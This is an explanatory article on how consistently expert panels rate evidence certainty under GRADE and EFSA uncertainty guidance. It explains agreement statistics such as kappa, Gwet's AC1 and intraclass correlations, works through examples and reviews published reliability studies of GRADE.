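# How reliably expert panels rate the certainty of evidence: GRADE, food safety and AI hazards

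## What are the panels judging, and why does agreement matter?

Expert panels in medicine and food safety mostly read other people's studies and report how far a decision-maker can rely on them. In medicine, they usually use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. In food safety, scientists working for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, state how uncertain their own conclusions are, as a probability if possible. Both kinds of rating depend on judgment, so two competent panels could read the same studies and report different levels of certainty. Researchers can measure how often that happens. Panels that rate evidence on the hazards of artificial intelligence face the same problem, and their members start from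 sharply opposed views.

### How a GRADE rating comes about

Systematic reviewers gather all the studies they can find on one question and usually pool the results in a meta-analysis, which gives a single estimate of the effect with a confidence interval. GRADE raters then judge the certainty of the evidence. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) defines certainty as the extent to which one can be confident that the estimate is close to the quantity of interest. It sets out the rating procedure for Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, and reports that over 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted GRADE.

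Panels rate certainty separately for each outcome, so one set of trials can receive different grades. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The certainty was high for blood clots without symptoms, where stockings cut the risk to about a tenth (risk ratio 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.26). It was moderate for clots in superficial veins, because the confidence interval (0.18 to 1.13) included a small increase in risk. It was low for swelling, because the trials measured it without blinding and on an unvalidated scale.

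The starting level depends on study design. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high. Non-randomised studies start at low, because the people who got the treatment may already have differed from those who didn't. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies, may start these studies at high instead. They should then generally take off two levels for the lack of randomisation, so most such evidence still ends up at low.

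Five domains can lower the rating.

- Risk of bias covers faults in the design and conduct of the studies, such as an allocation sequence that staff could foresee, unblinded assessment of a subjective outcome, or a heavy loss of participants.
- Inconsistency means that the studies gave widely differing results and the reviewers can find no plausible explanation.
- Evidence suffers from indirectness when it answers a neighbouring question: other patients, a surrogate outcome, or drugs A and B each against placebo when the question was A against B.
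- Imprecision is the domain for random error, which shows in the width of the confidence interval.
- Publication bias is the risk that studies with unwelcome results never appeared in print.

In each domain, the rater decides whether the problem is not serious, serious (one level down) or very serious (two levels down). The lowest possible rating is very low. If all the trials lacked concealment and blinding and lost more than half their patients, the rater would lower the certainty by two levels for risk of bias alone.

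Three things can raise a rating, mostly for non-randomised studies: a large effect, a dose-response gradient (larger doses go with larger effects), and confounding that would have worked against the result, as when the sicker patients received a drug and still did better.

*Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* (Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis, 2023) lists the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) among the bodies that endorse GRADE. AHRQ gave its reviewers a variant of the system. The original version of this variant had four required domains (risk of bias, consistency, directness and precision), and publication bias was optional. Its lowest grade is "insufficient", for when there is no evidence or the evidence permits no conclusion. GRADE's "very low" still describes the certainty of an estimate, so the bottom categories of the two scales are not quite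 the same, and neither are the tasks that raters perform when they use them.

The rules of GRADE have also changed. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) presents a shorter restatement of the system to remedy out-of-date and poorly organised guidance that built up in many papers over 20 years. Raters who learned GRADE from different papers may well have learned somewhat different rules.

### One outcome, two raters

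In an invented example, five randomised trials tested home visits by a physiotherapist after a hip fracture. The outcome is a fall that leads to hospital admission within a year, which happened to 120 of 1,200 patients with usual care and 90 of 1,200 with visits. The risk ratio is 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97), or 25 fewer admissions per 1,000 patients (42 fewer to 3 fewer). The trials had similar results and enrolled the right kind of patient, and nothing suggests that other trials are missing. The certainty rating therefore starts at high and is not lowered for inconsistency, indirectness or publication bias. The panel still has to judge risk of bias and imprecision.

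In three of the five trials, the staff who recorded hospital admissions knew which patients had received visits. Reviewers marked these trials as raising "some concerns", which the rules from Schünemann and colleagues allow raters to treat as either no limitation or a serious one. Two raters can therefore follow the rules and still disagree. One leaves the rating unchanged because a hospital admission is an objective fact. The other lowers it by one level because somebody had to decide whether a fall caused the admission, and knowing the patient's group could influence that decision.

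Raters can also disagree about imprecision. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tells raters to choose a threshold and to rate down if the confidence interval crosses it. The threshold may be no effect or the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients perceive as important. An interval from 42 fewer to 3 fewer admissions per 1,000 does not cross zero, so a rater who uses no effect as the threshold does not rate down. A rater who thinks that a reduction of less than 10 per 1,000 is unimportant rates down one level, because the interval crosses that threshold.

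| | Threshold: no effect | Threshold: 10 fewer per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias judged not serious | High | Moderate |
| Bias judged serious | Moderate | Low |

This problem arises in real reviews. Guyatt and colleagues work through one on corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The certainty rating drops one level if the threshold is 10 deaths per 1,000, but not if it is 5.

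The grade also determines the wording that doctors read. Guyatt and colleagues recommend saying that a treatment "improves" an outcome when the certainty of evidence is high, "likely" improves it when certainty is moderate, and "may" improve it when certainty is low. So, based on the same five trials, a doctor could read either that home visits reduce admissions or that they may reduce them by an important amount.

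The raters disagree about imprecision because they are rating different claims, one that there is some reduction and the other that there is an important reduction. Fixing the threshold beforehand removes this disagreement. They disagree about bias even though they are rating the same claim, and no rule settles which rating is right. The table does not show that raters can also reach the same grade for different reasons. If one rates the evidence as moderate because of bias and another because of imprecision, they disagree on both domains, but a study that compared only final grades would count them as agreeing.

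### What EFSA asks of its assessors

A food-safety assessor instead has to say how uncertain a conclusion is. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) requires this for every EFSA assessment. A working group of scientists usually drafts the assessment, and a standing panel reviews and adopts it.

The working group has to list the sources of uncertainty that it has identified. Some sit in the inputs, such as imprecise measurements, missing studies or extrapolation from one population to another. Others sit in the methods, such as the choice of statistical model or a factor that the assessors left out. (Routine assessments that follow a standard procedure get off lightly: the assessors check for unusual uncertainties and, if there are none, report just that.)

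Assessors must also define the question precisely enough that some study or procedure could answer it, at least in principle. For example, they should ask whether mean exposure to a chemical exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, rather than whether exposure is "high". An assessor can then judge the probability that exposure exceeds that level to be, say, less than 10%. EFSA provides a scale of probability ranges with matching words, from "almost impossible" (0–1%) through "likely" (66–90%) to "almost certain" (99–100%). If assessors cannot rule out any part of the range from 0 to 100%, they report the matter as inconclusive.

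Assessors may be unable to quantify some uncertainties. They then describe these in words, which must not suggest how large the uncertainties are. Benford and colleagues reason that someone who calls an unquantified uncertainty "minor" has already judged its effect, and should go back and include it in the probability.

GRADE raters reach their answer by counting levels. EFSA's guidance discourages that kind of arithmetic. Assessors may score individual sources of uncertainty on a scale, but they should not combine the scores with a matrix or fixed rule without an explicit reason for that rule. In the simplest version of the procedure, they make a single judgment of probability based on the whole list of sources. Two assessors could therefore write identical lists and still give very different probabilities, with no record of downgrades to show where their judgments diverged.

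In the opinion *Welfare of broilers on farm* (2023), each expert first worked alone, assigning every conclusion one of three certainty ranges (above 50%, 66–100% or 90–100%). The experts then explained their reasons to the group and agreed on one range for each conclusion. *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones* (2024) used a probabilistic model for part of the uncertainty and consensus judgment for the sources outside the model.

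### Certainty, probability and recommendation

How good the evidence is, how probable the harm is, and what anyone should do about it are separate questions that are easily confused. In the stockings trials, none of the 2,821 participants developed a clot with symptoms. Schünemann and colleagues note that raters may call the certainty high in such a case, provided that the trials assessed the outcome properly. The trials would then be excellent evidence that such clots are rare. The opposite case is more dangerous to misread. If a chemical has been examined in only a handful of poor studies, a rating of "very low" describes the quality of that evidence, and the chemical may still be injuring many people.

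"Probability" can mean how often a harm occurs in a population or how sure the assessors are that this frequency exceeds a given level. EFSA's scale covers only the second meaning. An assessor might be 95% sure that a harm affects fewer than one person in 10,000, but a reader who noticed only the 95% would be needlessly alarmed.

Deciding what to do comes after rating the certainty of the evidence. According to *Core GRADE 7*, the last article in the 2025 series, panels make a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences of a treatment clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional recommendation when the balance is less clear. EFSA gives the two steps to different people. Assessors characterise the uncertainty, and decision-makers work out what it means for the decision. Assessors should also remove words like "safe" and "negligible" from their questions, because these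 words imply a view about what risk is acceptable.

GRADE does not fully separate certainty ratings from value judgments. A minimal important difference is a judgment about what matters to patients, and it directly affects the certainty rating. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest the no-effect threshold for review authors who would rather leave such choices to a guideline panel. Two panels may therefore read the evidence in the same way but give different grades because they disagree about how large a reduction in deaths or falls is important.

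### Why it matters who sits on the panel

A doctor or regulator uses the certainty rating instead of reading the trials. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, argue that decision-makers need to know the degree of certainty because it determines how much they should rely on an assessment. A rating is useful for this only to the extent that it reflects the evidence. Suppose one review rates the evidence on a drug as moderate and another rates the evidence on its rival as low. If a change of raters can easily shift a grade by a level, the reader can't tell whether the rival has worse evidence or just had a stricter panel.

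Cochrane requires its reviewers to justify every downgrade in writing, which helps somewhat because a sceptical reader can find the step that looks wrong and redo it. But few readers have time to do this, and they can learn little from one panel's reasons about what a different panel would have decided.

Benford and colleagues, setting out EFSA's own theory, call uncertainty "personal and temporal", meaning that it belongs to particular assessors at a particular time and that there is no single true uncertainty for them to find. On that view, two panels could report different probabilities without either having made a mistake. This seems right, particularly if one panel knows things that the other does not. But the decision-maker still has to act on one of the two numbers, and would want to know how much it depends on the choice of panel.

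It matters whose agreement a study has measured. Meader, King and colleagues (2014), in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, point out that the amount of guidance makes it hard for one person to apply GRADE the same way across assessments, and hard for colleagues on a team to match each other. Cochrane advises that two people should ideally rate independently and then reach a consensus rating. Agreement within a team is how often their ratings match before they discuss them. The consensus rating alone is not evidence of reliability, because the two raters settle on it together.

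To measure agreement between teams, researchers compare the ratings of two teams that assessed the same evidence without contact with each other. Meader and colleagues describe a study by the GRADE Working Group, which develops GRADE, that did this on a small scale. It compared one pair's consensus with another pair's, alongside the more usual comparison of individuals.

Members of a team can agree closely with each other but disagree with other teams. In the hip-fracture example, suppose that one team's protocol sets the threshold at no effect and another's sets it at 10 fewer admissions per 1,000. Everyone on the first team would not rate down for imprecision, and everyone on the second would rate down by one level. Shared training or deference to a senior colleague could produce the same pattern less visibly. A guideline normally gives its users only one team's ratings, so they most need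 to know how well different teams agree. This also takes more work to measure than agreement within a team, because a second team has to repeat all the ratings.

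## How is agreement between raters measured?

Suppose two raters separately judge whether the risk of bias is serious in each of 100 bodies of evidence. The simplest measure of their agreement is percent agreement, the percentage of items on which they gave the same answer. A guideline user can see from it how often another rater would have given the same answer. With more than two raters, researchers usually average it over all pairs.

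However, two raters would agree on some items even if they were guessing. If each answered "serious" at random half the time, they would match on about 50 of the 100. Researchers therefore usually report a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. There are several such coefficients, and they can give very different values for the same ratings.

### Cohen's kappa

Kappa compares the observed agreement, P, with the agreement expected by chance, C:

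kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

The numerator is how much the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often than that. C, the agreement expected by chance, is the share of items that rater A put in a category multiplied by the share that rater B put there, summed over all categories.

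Here are two possible sets of ratings. The last column gives AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| | Both "not serious" | Only A "serious" | Only B "serious" | Both "serious" | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided set | 88 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 |

In the balanced set, each rater used each category 50 times, so C is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each rater answered "not serious" 93 times, so C is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, and kappa is 0.03 / 0.13 = 0.23.

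Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues discuss it in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), using the ratings of three evaluators who judged the quality of 57 randomised trials. The low kappa in the lopsided set does reflect a real disagreement. At least one rater saw serious bias in 12 items, but both saw it in only 2 of them, so the raters may not reliably pick out the same badly biased evidence. However, 12 items is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for that kappa runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in the balanced set.

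*Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI* also describes a second odd property of kappa, which can be higher when the raters use the categories at different rates. If two raters agree on 60 of 100 items and both answer "serious" 50 times, kappa is 0.20. If they still agree on 60 items but one answers "serious" 70 times and the other 30 times, C falls to 0.42 and kappa rises to 0.31, even though one rater is now harsher than the other.

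Kappa is uninformative when a rater puts every item in one category. If rater A answers "not serious" for all 100 items and rater B does so for 90, they agree on 90% of items, but C is also 1 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90, so kappa is zero. P and C are equal however B rates the items, so kappa is always zero unless B also answers "not serious" every time, in which case the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Rater A's ratings would look the same whether A had read everything carefully and found no serious bias or had read nothing, so a kappa of zero here is not evidence that the raters judge badly.

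### Gwet's AC1

AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement, C, differently. C is the sum of q × (1 − q) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one, where q is the share of all raters' combined ratings that fall in a given category. With two categories, C is 2 × q × (1 − q). In the lopsided set, C is therefore 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, and AC1 is 0.77 / 0.87 = 0.89.

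Gwet assumes that raters agree by chance only when they are guessing, and the formula uses an even spread of ratings as a sign of guessing. With two categories, Gwet's C can't exceed 0.5. Kappa's C can reach 1, which Gwet considers an error, according to *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, a study that applied both coefficients to diagnoses of personality disorder.

AC1 can be high even when raters are guessing, if they strongly favour one answer. Two raters who read nothing and each answer "not serious" at random 93% of the time would agree on about 87% of items. Their kappa would be around 0, but their AC1 would be around 0.85. So a high AC1 on lopsided ratings shows that the raters' answers usually match, but not that the raters can tell one body of evidence from another. Ideally, a study of lopsided ratings should publish both coefficients and the table of counts, so that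 readers can see why the coefficients differ.

### Weighted kappa

GRADE has four ordered levels, and a disagreement between high and moderate is less serious than one between high and very low. Ordinary kappa counts both equally as disagreements. Weighted kappa, which *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) traces to a 1968 paper by Cohen, gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. The formula stays the same, but P and C become average credits. A match gets a credit of 1, and the widest possible disagreement gets 0. On a four-level scale, linear weights give 2/3 for a one-level difference and 1/3 for a two-level difference, while quadratic weights give 8/9 and 5/9.

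The choice of weights can matter a great deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the diagnoses of two neurologists who had sorted 149 patients into certain, probable, possible and doubtful (or no) multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 64 patients (43%) and were one level apart on another 64. These results follow from the published counts:

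| Method | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.21 |
| AC1 | 0.26 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.38 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.52 |
| Kappa after merging the four categories into two | 0.41 |

The last row comes from combining "certain" with "probable" and "possible" with "doubtful". As *Measurement in Health and Disease* explains, merging neighbouring categories on an ordered scale tends to raise kappa, because most disagreements are between neighbouring categories and merging hides many of them. A study that combined GRADE's low and very low grades would therefore probably report better agreement than one that kept them separate.

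The weights should reflect how much a disagreement matters to the people who use the rating. A credit of 8/9 seems too high for a one-level difference in GRADE, since that difference can change the wording that doctors read. A study should at least name its weights, because a weighted kappa of 0.5 could mean quite different things depending on them.

### The intraclass correlation

For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation (ICC). They also use it for ordered grades that they have turned into numbers, which assumes that the steps between grades are equal. The ICC splits the variance in the ratings into parts. Let I be the variance that comes from real differences between items, R the variance that comes from some raters being generally stricter than others, and E everything left over, including slips and disagreements about particular items. Then:

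ICC for absolute agreement = I / (I + R + E)

ICC for consistency = I / (I + E)

Consistency leaves out R. It shows whether raters put the items in the same order with the same gaps between them, while absolute agreement shows whether they give the same scores. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) expresses the difference algebraically. If x and y are two raters' scores, absolute agreement concerns how nearly y = x, and consistency concerns how nearly y = x + c, where c is a constant difference.

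Suppose rater A grades six bodies of evidence as high, high, moderate, moderate, low and low, and rater B grades each one level lower. With the grades coded from 4 (high) to 1 (very low), I is 0.8, R is 0.5 and E is 0. The ICC for consistency is a perfect 1.00, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62. The raters never give the same grade, so their percent agreement is zero, and their kappa is −0.29.

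Absolute agreement is usually the right choice for certainty ratings, because a doctor uses the grade itself and not a ranking. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that consistency is enough for ranking items and picking out the top and bottom ones, but not for finding items above a fixed score. Consistency is still worth reporting next to absolute agreement. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) points out that if consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, this indicates systematic bias between raters. Such bias may be easier to fix than scattered disagreement, for instance by agreeing on a threshold for imprecision.

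Koo and Li list ten forms of the ICC, some of which treat the raters in the study as the only raters of interest. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, argues that this is seldom if ever appropriate, because researchers nearly always want to generalise to other people who could have done the rating. Researchers who study GRADE ratings do want to generalise in this way.

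### One rater or the average of several

An ICC can describe the reliability of a single person's rating or of the average of several people's ratings. The average is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the increase.

1. Let I be the variance between items and N the variance of one rater's errors, including any general strictness (so N = R + E for absolute agreement). The reliability of one rating is r = I / (I + N).
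2. If k raters make independent errors, the variance of their average error is N / k. The differences between items stay the same. The reliability of the average is therefore r_k = I / (I + N / k).
3. Multiply the top and bottom by k. This gives r_k = k I / (k I + N).
4. Choose units in which the total variance, I + N, equals 1. Then I = r and N = 1 − r, and the formula becomes r_k = k r / (k r + 1 − r).
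5. Rearranging the bottom line gives r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

If a single rater's reliability is 0.50, the average of two raters has a reliability of 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67. With three raters, the reliability is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, and with four it is 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.80. Each extra rater adds less than the one before, and reaching 0.90 would take nine raters.

*A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations* reports a mean single-rater ICC of 0.73 for four reviewers scoring medical guidelines. From that figure, the formula predicts an ICC of 0.92 for the average of the four reviewers' scores, close to the reported 0.91.

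With enough raters, almost any average looks reliable, even if the individual raters disagree. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people rated six items for accuracy. The ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average of the group. The first figure measures absolute agreement and the second measures consistency, but averaging accounts for nearly all of the gap. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the 0.99 might think that these people agreed with each other. A study should report the single-rater figure if one person will do the rating in practice, and the averaged figure only if users will receive an average.

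GRADE panels normally reach a consensus through discussion, whereas the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of averaged ratings. A persuasive member could pull the group's rating toward their own, and the panel would then gain less reliability than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters misjudge the same item in the same direction, perhaps because they had the same training, averaging does not remove the error, and the ICC counts it as a real difference between items.

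### Why the choice of items matters

A coefficient can fall without any change in how the raters behave. The ICC, for example, depends on how much the items differ as well as on the size of the raters' errors. Suppose the variance of a rater's errors is 0.5. If the items differ a lot, with a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. If the same raters then rate more similar items, with a variance of 0.125, the ICC is 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.5) = 0.20, even though their errors are the same size as before.

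Kappa behaves similarly. If two raters each classify 95% of items correctly, whichever category an item belongs to, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of items in any set. Kappa is 0.81 if half of the items truly have serious bias but 0.45 if only 5% do, while AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89. Two studies could therefore report very different kappas for equally skilled raters just because one included more varied evidence.

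In *Reliability Testing of the AHRQ EPC Approach* (2012), Berkman, Lohr and colleagues gave 22 experienced reviewers ten exercises in rating evidence. Every randomised trial in the exercises already carried a quality rating of "fair", and the reviewers, unsurprisingly, scored the trials' risk of bias as "medium" about 83% of the time. Any two reviewers agreed on about 70% of the scores. The published AC1 is 0.67, but a multi-rater kappa calculated from the published percentages is −0.01. Because the trials all had the same quality rating, the reviewers' scores cannot show whether they would have recognised a real difference in risk of bias.

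Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and at least three raters. The items should be only about as varied as the evidence the panel will judge. Otherwise, a researcher could get a high coefficient by mixing excellent trials with very poor ones, even though the raters usually judge cases in between.

### "Fair", "moderate", "substantial"

Many studies turn their coefficients into words. The usual scale comes from Landis and Koch.

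| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. They did not base the boundaries on the consequences of disagreement or on data about what users need.

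Other scales use different cut-offs. Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. Cicchetti's scale, which *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning* used for scores of surgical results, has cut-offs at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75. So a value of 0.45 is "moderate" to Landis and Koch, "fair" to Cicchetti and "poor" to Koo and Li.

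The labels also don't account for how precise the estimate is. Gwet's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* shows that a coefficient of 0.50 from two raters, ten items and two categories is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although it counts as moderate on the usual scales. In his simulations, even random ratings could be labelled "excellent" when the study was small. Gwet accepts the Landis and Koch scale but recommends choosing the highest label that the true coefficient has a more than 95% probability of reaching or exceeding.

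Using the scale for AC1 is also inappropriate, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, because values of kappa and AC1 are not comparable. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* notes that AC1 is generally higher than kappa and has no thresholds of its own yet. Berkman and colleagues chose AC1 to avoid the kappa paradox but then used kappa's labels. They therefore rate their reviewers' agreement on risk of bias in trials as "substantial", although its kappa of −0.01 would have made it "poor". Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers who want to defend a rating method could search for the coefficient that makes it look best. Choosing the coefficient before collecting the ratings would prevent that.

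## How closely do trained raters agree when they apply GRADE?

The GRADE Working Group tested a pilot version of the system in the 2000s. Seventeen raters graded the evidence on 12 outcomes from a single systematic review, using only prepared summary tables. Berkman and colleagues, who describe the pilot as background to their own study, give its kappa as 0.27. Agreement varied widely between outcomes, from a kappa slightly below zero for four of them to 0.82 for one.

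At least five teams have since tested GRADE or a close variant, and their figures for agreement on the overall grade range from 0.18 to 0.72. That range exaggerates how much agreement differed between the teams' raters, because the teams used different coefficients and one apparently reported the reliability of an average.

### The most favourable result

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, obtained the highest figures. Their raters were 10 students of health research methodology and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group. Everyone completed two training exercises and then worked alone on 16 outcomes. For each outcome, a rater first recorded an overall impression of the evidence and then rated it again by following GRADE. (Randomly formed pairs later settled on a consensus rating, which did not improve reliability.)

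| Reliability for two raters (95% confidence interval) | Students | Working Group members |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 0.31 (0.21 to 0.42) | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| With GRADE | 0.66 (0.56 to 0.75) | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.79) |

GRADE more than doubled reliability in both groups. The comparison slightly favours GRADE, because the raters always gave their impression first and so knew the evidence better when they applied the system. But a second look alone seems unlikely to produce so large a gap. GRADE's developers were no more consistent than the students when they relied on their impressions.

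Mustafa and colleagues report 0.66 "for two raters" and higher figures for three and four raters, up to 0.84. These figures almost certainly measure how reliable the raters' average grade is, rather than how well one rater's grades match another's. An average becomes more reliable as raters are added, but there is no reason for agreement between individuals to rise.

If so, the Spearman-Brown formula from the previous section gives the single-rater value. With two raters, r_2 = 2r / (1 + r), which rearranges to r = r_2 / (2 − r_2). For the students, r is 0.66 / 1.34 = 0.49, and for the Working Group members it is 0.72 / 1.28 = 0.56. Putting these values into the general formula gives predictions for three and four raters.

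| | Predicted: students | Predicted: members | Published, in the order given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80, then 0.74 |
| Four raters | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84, then 0.79 |

Judging from the arithmetic, the abstract probably swaps the students' and members' figures for three and four raters. It gives the students' figure first for two raters. If it kept that order throughout, the students' figure was lower than the members' for two raters but much higher for three, which makes little sense for averages of the same people's ratings. If the order is reversed for three and four raters, every published figure is within 0.01 of its predicted value, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

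The same conversion gives confidence intervals of roughly 0.39 to 0.60 for one student and 0.44 to 0.65 for one Working Group member. For the initial impressions, it gives single-rater reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.16, so GRADE still improved reliability a great deal. But Mustafa and colleagues' conclusion that two raters can reliably assess the evidence depends on averaging the two ratings. A guideline user who relies on one person's grade gets a reliability of about 0.5.

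*The Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation Reliability Study (the GRADERS)* (2012), a conference abstract, seems to describe an early stage of the same project. At that point 28 volunteers had rated four outcomes, and the researchers planned to use weighted kappa. They noted that close calls between four categories are hard to account for. A rater who hesitates between moderate and low has to pick one, and a colleague with nearly the same opinion may pick the other.

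### Lower figures from other tests

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, tested GRADE on three broad reviews from their own research centre. Two of four experienced reviewers independently rated the evidence in each review. Kappa for the overall grade was 0.44 across 51 assessments in the review of drugs for bronchiolitis, a lung infection, but only 0.18 across 36 assessments in the review of pain treatments after hip fracture.

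The third review covered operations and other treatments for torn shoulder tendons. One rater gave all 24 assessments the same grade, and the other rater agreed on 58% of them. Hartling and colleagues did not report a kappa for this review. Kappa would have been zero simply because one rater used a single grade, so reporting it would have added no information.

Berkman and colleagues had many more raters: 22 reviewers from AHRQ and from nine of the centres that write reviews for it. The ten exercises drew on two published reviews. Five compared the antidepressants fluoxetine and paroxetine, and the other five compared biological drugs for rheumatoid arthritis with oral drugs. The reviewers received a table with the design, size, quality rating and results of each study, and could consult the full articles. They then scored AHRQ's four required domains and chose an overall grade.

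The AC1 for that grade was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.25). It was hardly better for the four exercises that contained only randomised trials (0.22), or across all ten exercises for pairs who had reconciled their ratings (0.24).

With an AC1 of 0.20, two reviewers picked at random gave the same grade about 39% of the time. They were one level apart about 48% of the time and at least two levels apart in the remaining 13%. For example, on serious infections among arthritis patients, two reviewers graded the evidence as high, four as moderate, ten as low and six as insufficient.

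*CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, a 2018 conference abstract by Wu, Chung and colleagues, compares GRADE with CHIMERAS, a rival system that the team developed. The team randomly assigned raters to learn one of the two systems, and both groups rated evidence from the same 100 Cochrane reviews, 37 of drugs and 63 of other treatments. The single-rater ICC was 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) for GRADE and 0.54 (0.44 to 0.64) for CHIMERAS. Agreement between the joint ratings of pairs was higher, with ICCs of 0.52 for GRADE and 0.78 for CHIMERAS.

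Randomising the raters makes it less likely that one system got the more careful people. Caution about the gap between the systems is still warranted, because the developers of CHIMERAS ran the trial and the two single-rater intervals overlap. The GRADE group also rated 77% of the reviews as low or very low, and an ICC tends to be lower when the ratings bunch together. The trial is nonetheless useful for judging the reliability of GRADE, because it covered far more varied evidence than the other tests and reported the coefficient for one rater.

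The most recent test covered network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once, including some pairs compared indirectly through a third treatment. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis*, asked 13 assessors to apply both GRADE and CINeMA, another method for judging confidence in such networks. Each assessor rated two of the study's four networks, so each network had about six or seven raters. Assessors needed a median of 160 to 481 minutes per network with GRADE.

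Agreement between raters using GRADE, measured by Gwet's AC, ranged from 0.49 for seizure response to 0.70 for ischaemic stroke. With CINeMA, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.73. Gwet's coefficient also has a weighted form that gives partial credit for close ratings, so these values may not be directly comparable with Berkman's AC1 of 0.20.

The stroke network had the highest agreement coefficient for GRADE and the lowest for CINeMA. The high GRADE value is surprising because this network was the largest and most complex of the four. GRADE raters may have put most of the comparisons in the same category, which would raise Gwet's coefficient, or GRADE's rules may have happened to suit this network. The published coefficients don't show which explanation is right.

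### How much of the difference is real?

Some of the results can be converted to a common scale. Berkman and colleagues published the percentage of reviewers who chose each grade in each exercise. With the grades coded from 4 (high) to 1 (insufficient), those percentages give a single-rater ICC of about 0.35.

| Study | Raters | Items | Reported result for GRADE or its variant | Single-rater ICC |
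|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE pilot | 17 | 12 outcomes | Kappa 0.27 | Not available |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 25 | 16 outcomes | Reliability for two raters 0.66 and 0.72 | About 0.49 and 0.56 (inferred) |
| Hartling and colleagues | 2 per review | 51, 24 and 36 assessments | Kappa 0.44, none, 0.18 | Not available |
| Berkman and colleagues | 22 | 10 outcomes | AC1 0.20 | About 0.35 (calculated) |
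| Wu and colleagues | Two randomised groups | 100 reviews | ICC 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Minozzi and colleagues | 13 | 4 networks | Gwet's AC 0.49 to 0.70 | Not available |

The gap between 0.20 and 0.72 shrinks to one between roughly 0.35 and 0.56. Part of the difference came from averaging, and part from AC1 counting a one-level disagreement as just as bad as a three-level one. The conversion is rough, because the coefficient Mustafa and colleagues used may not be exactly an ICC. But it suggests that even in the most favourable test, about half or more of the variance in one rater's grades came from the rater or from noise.

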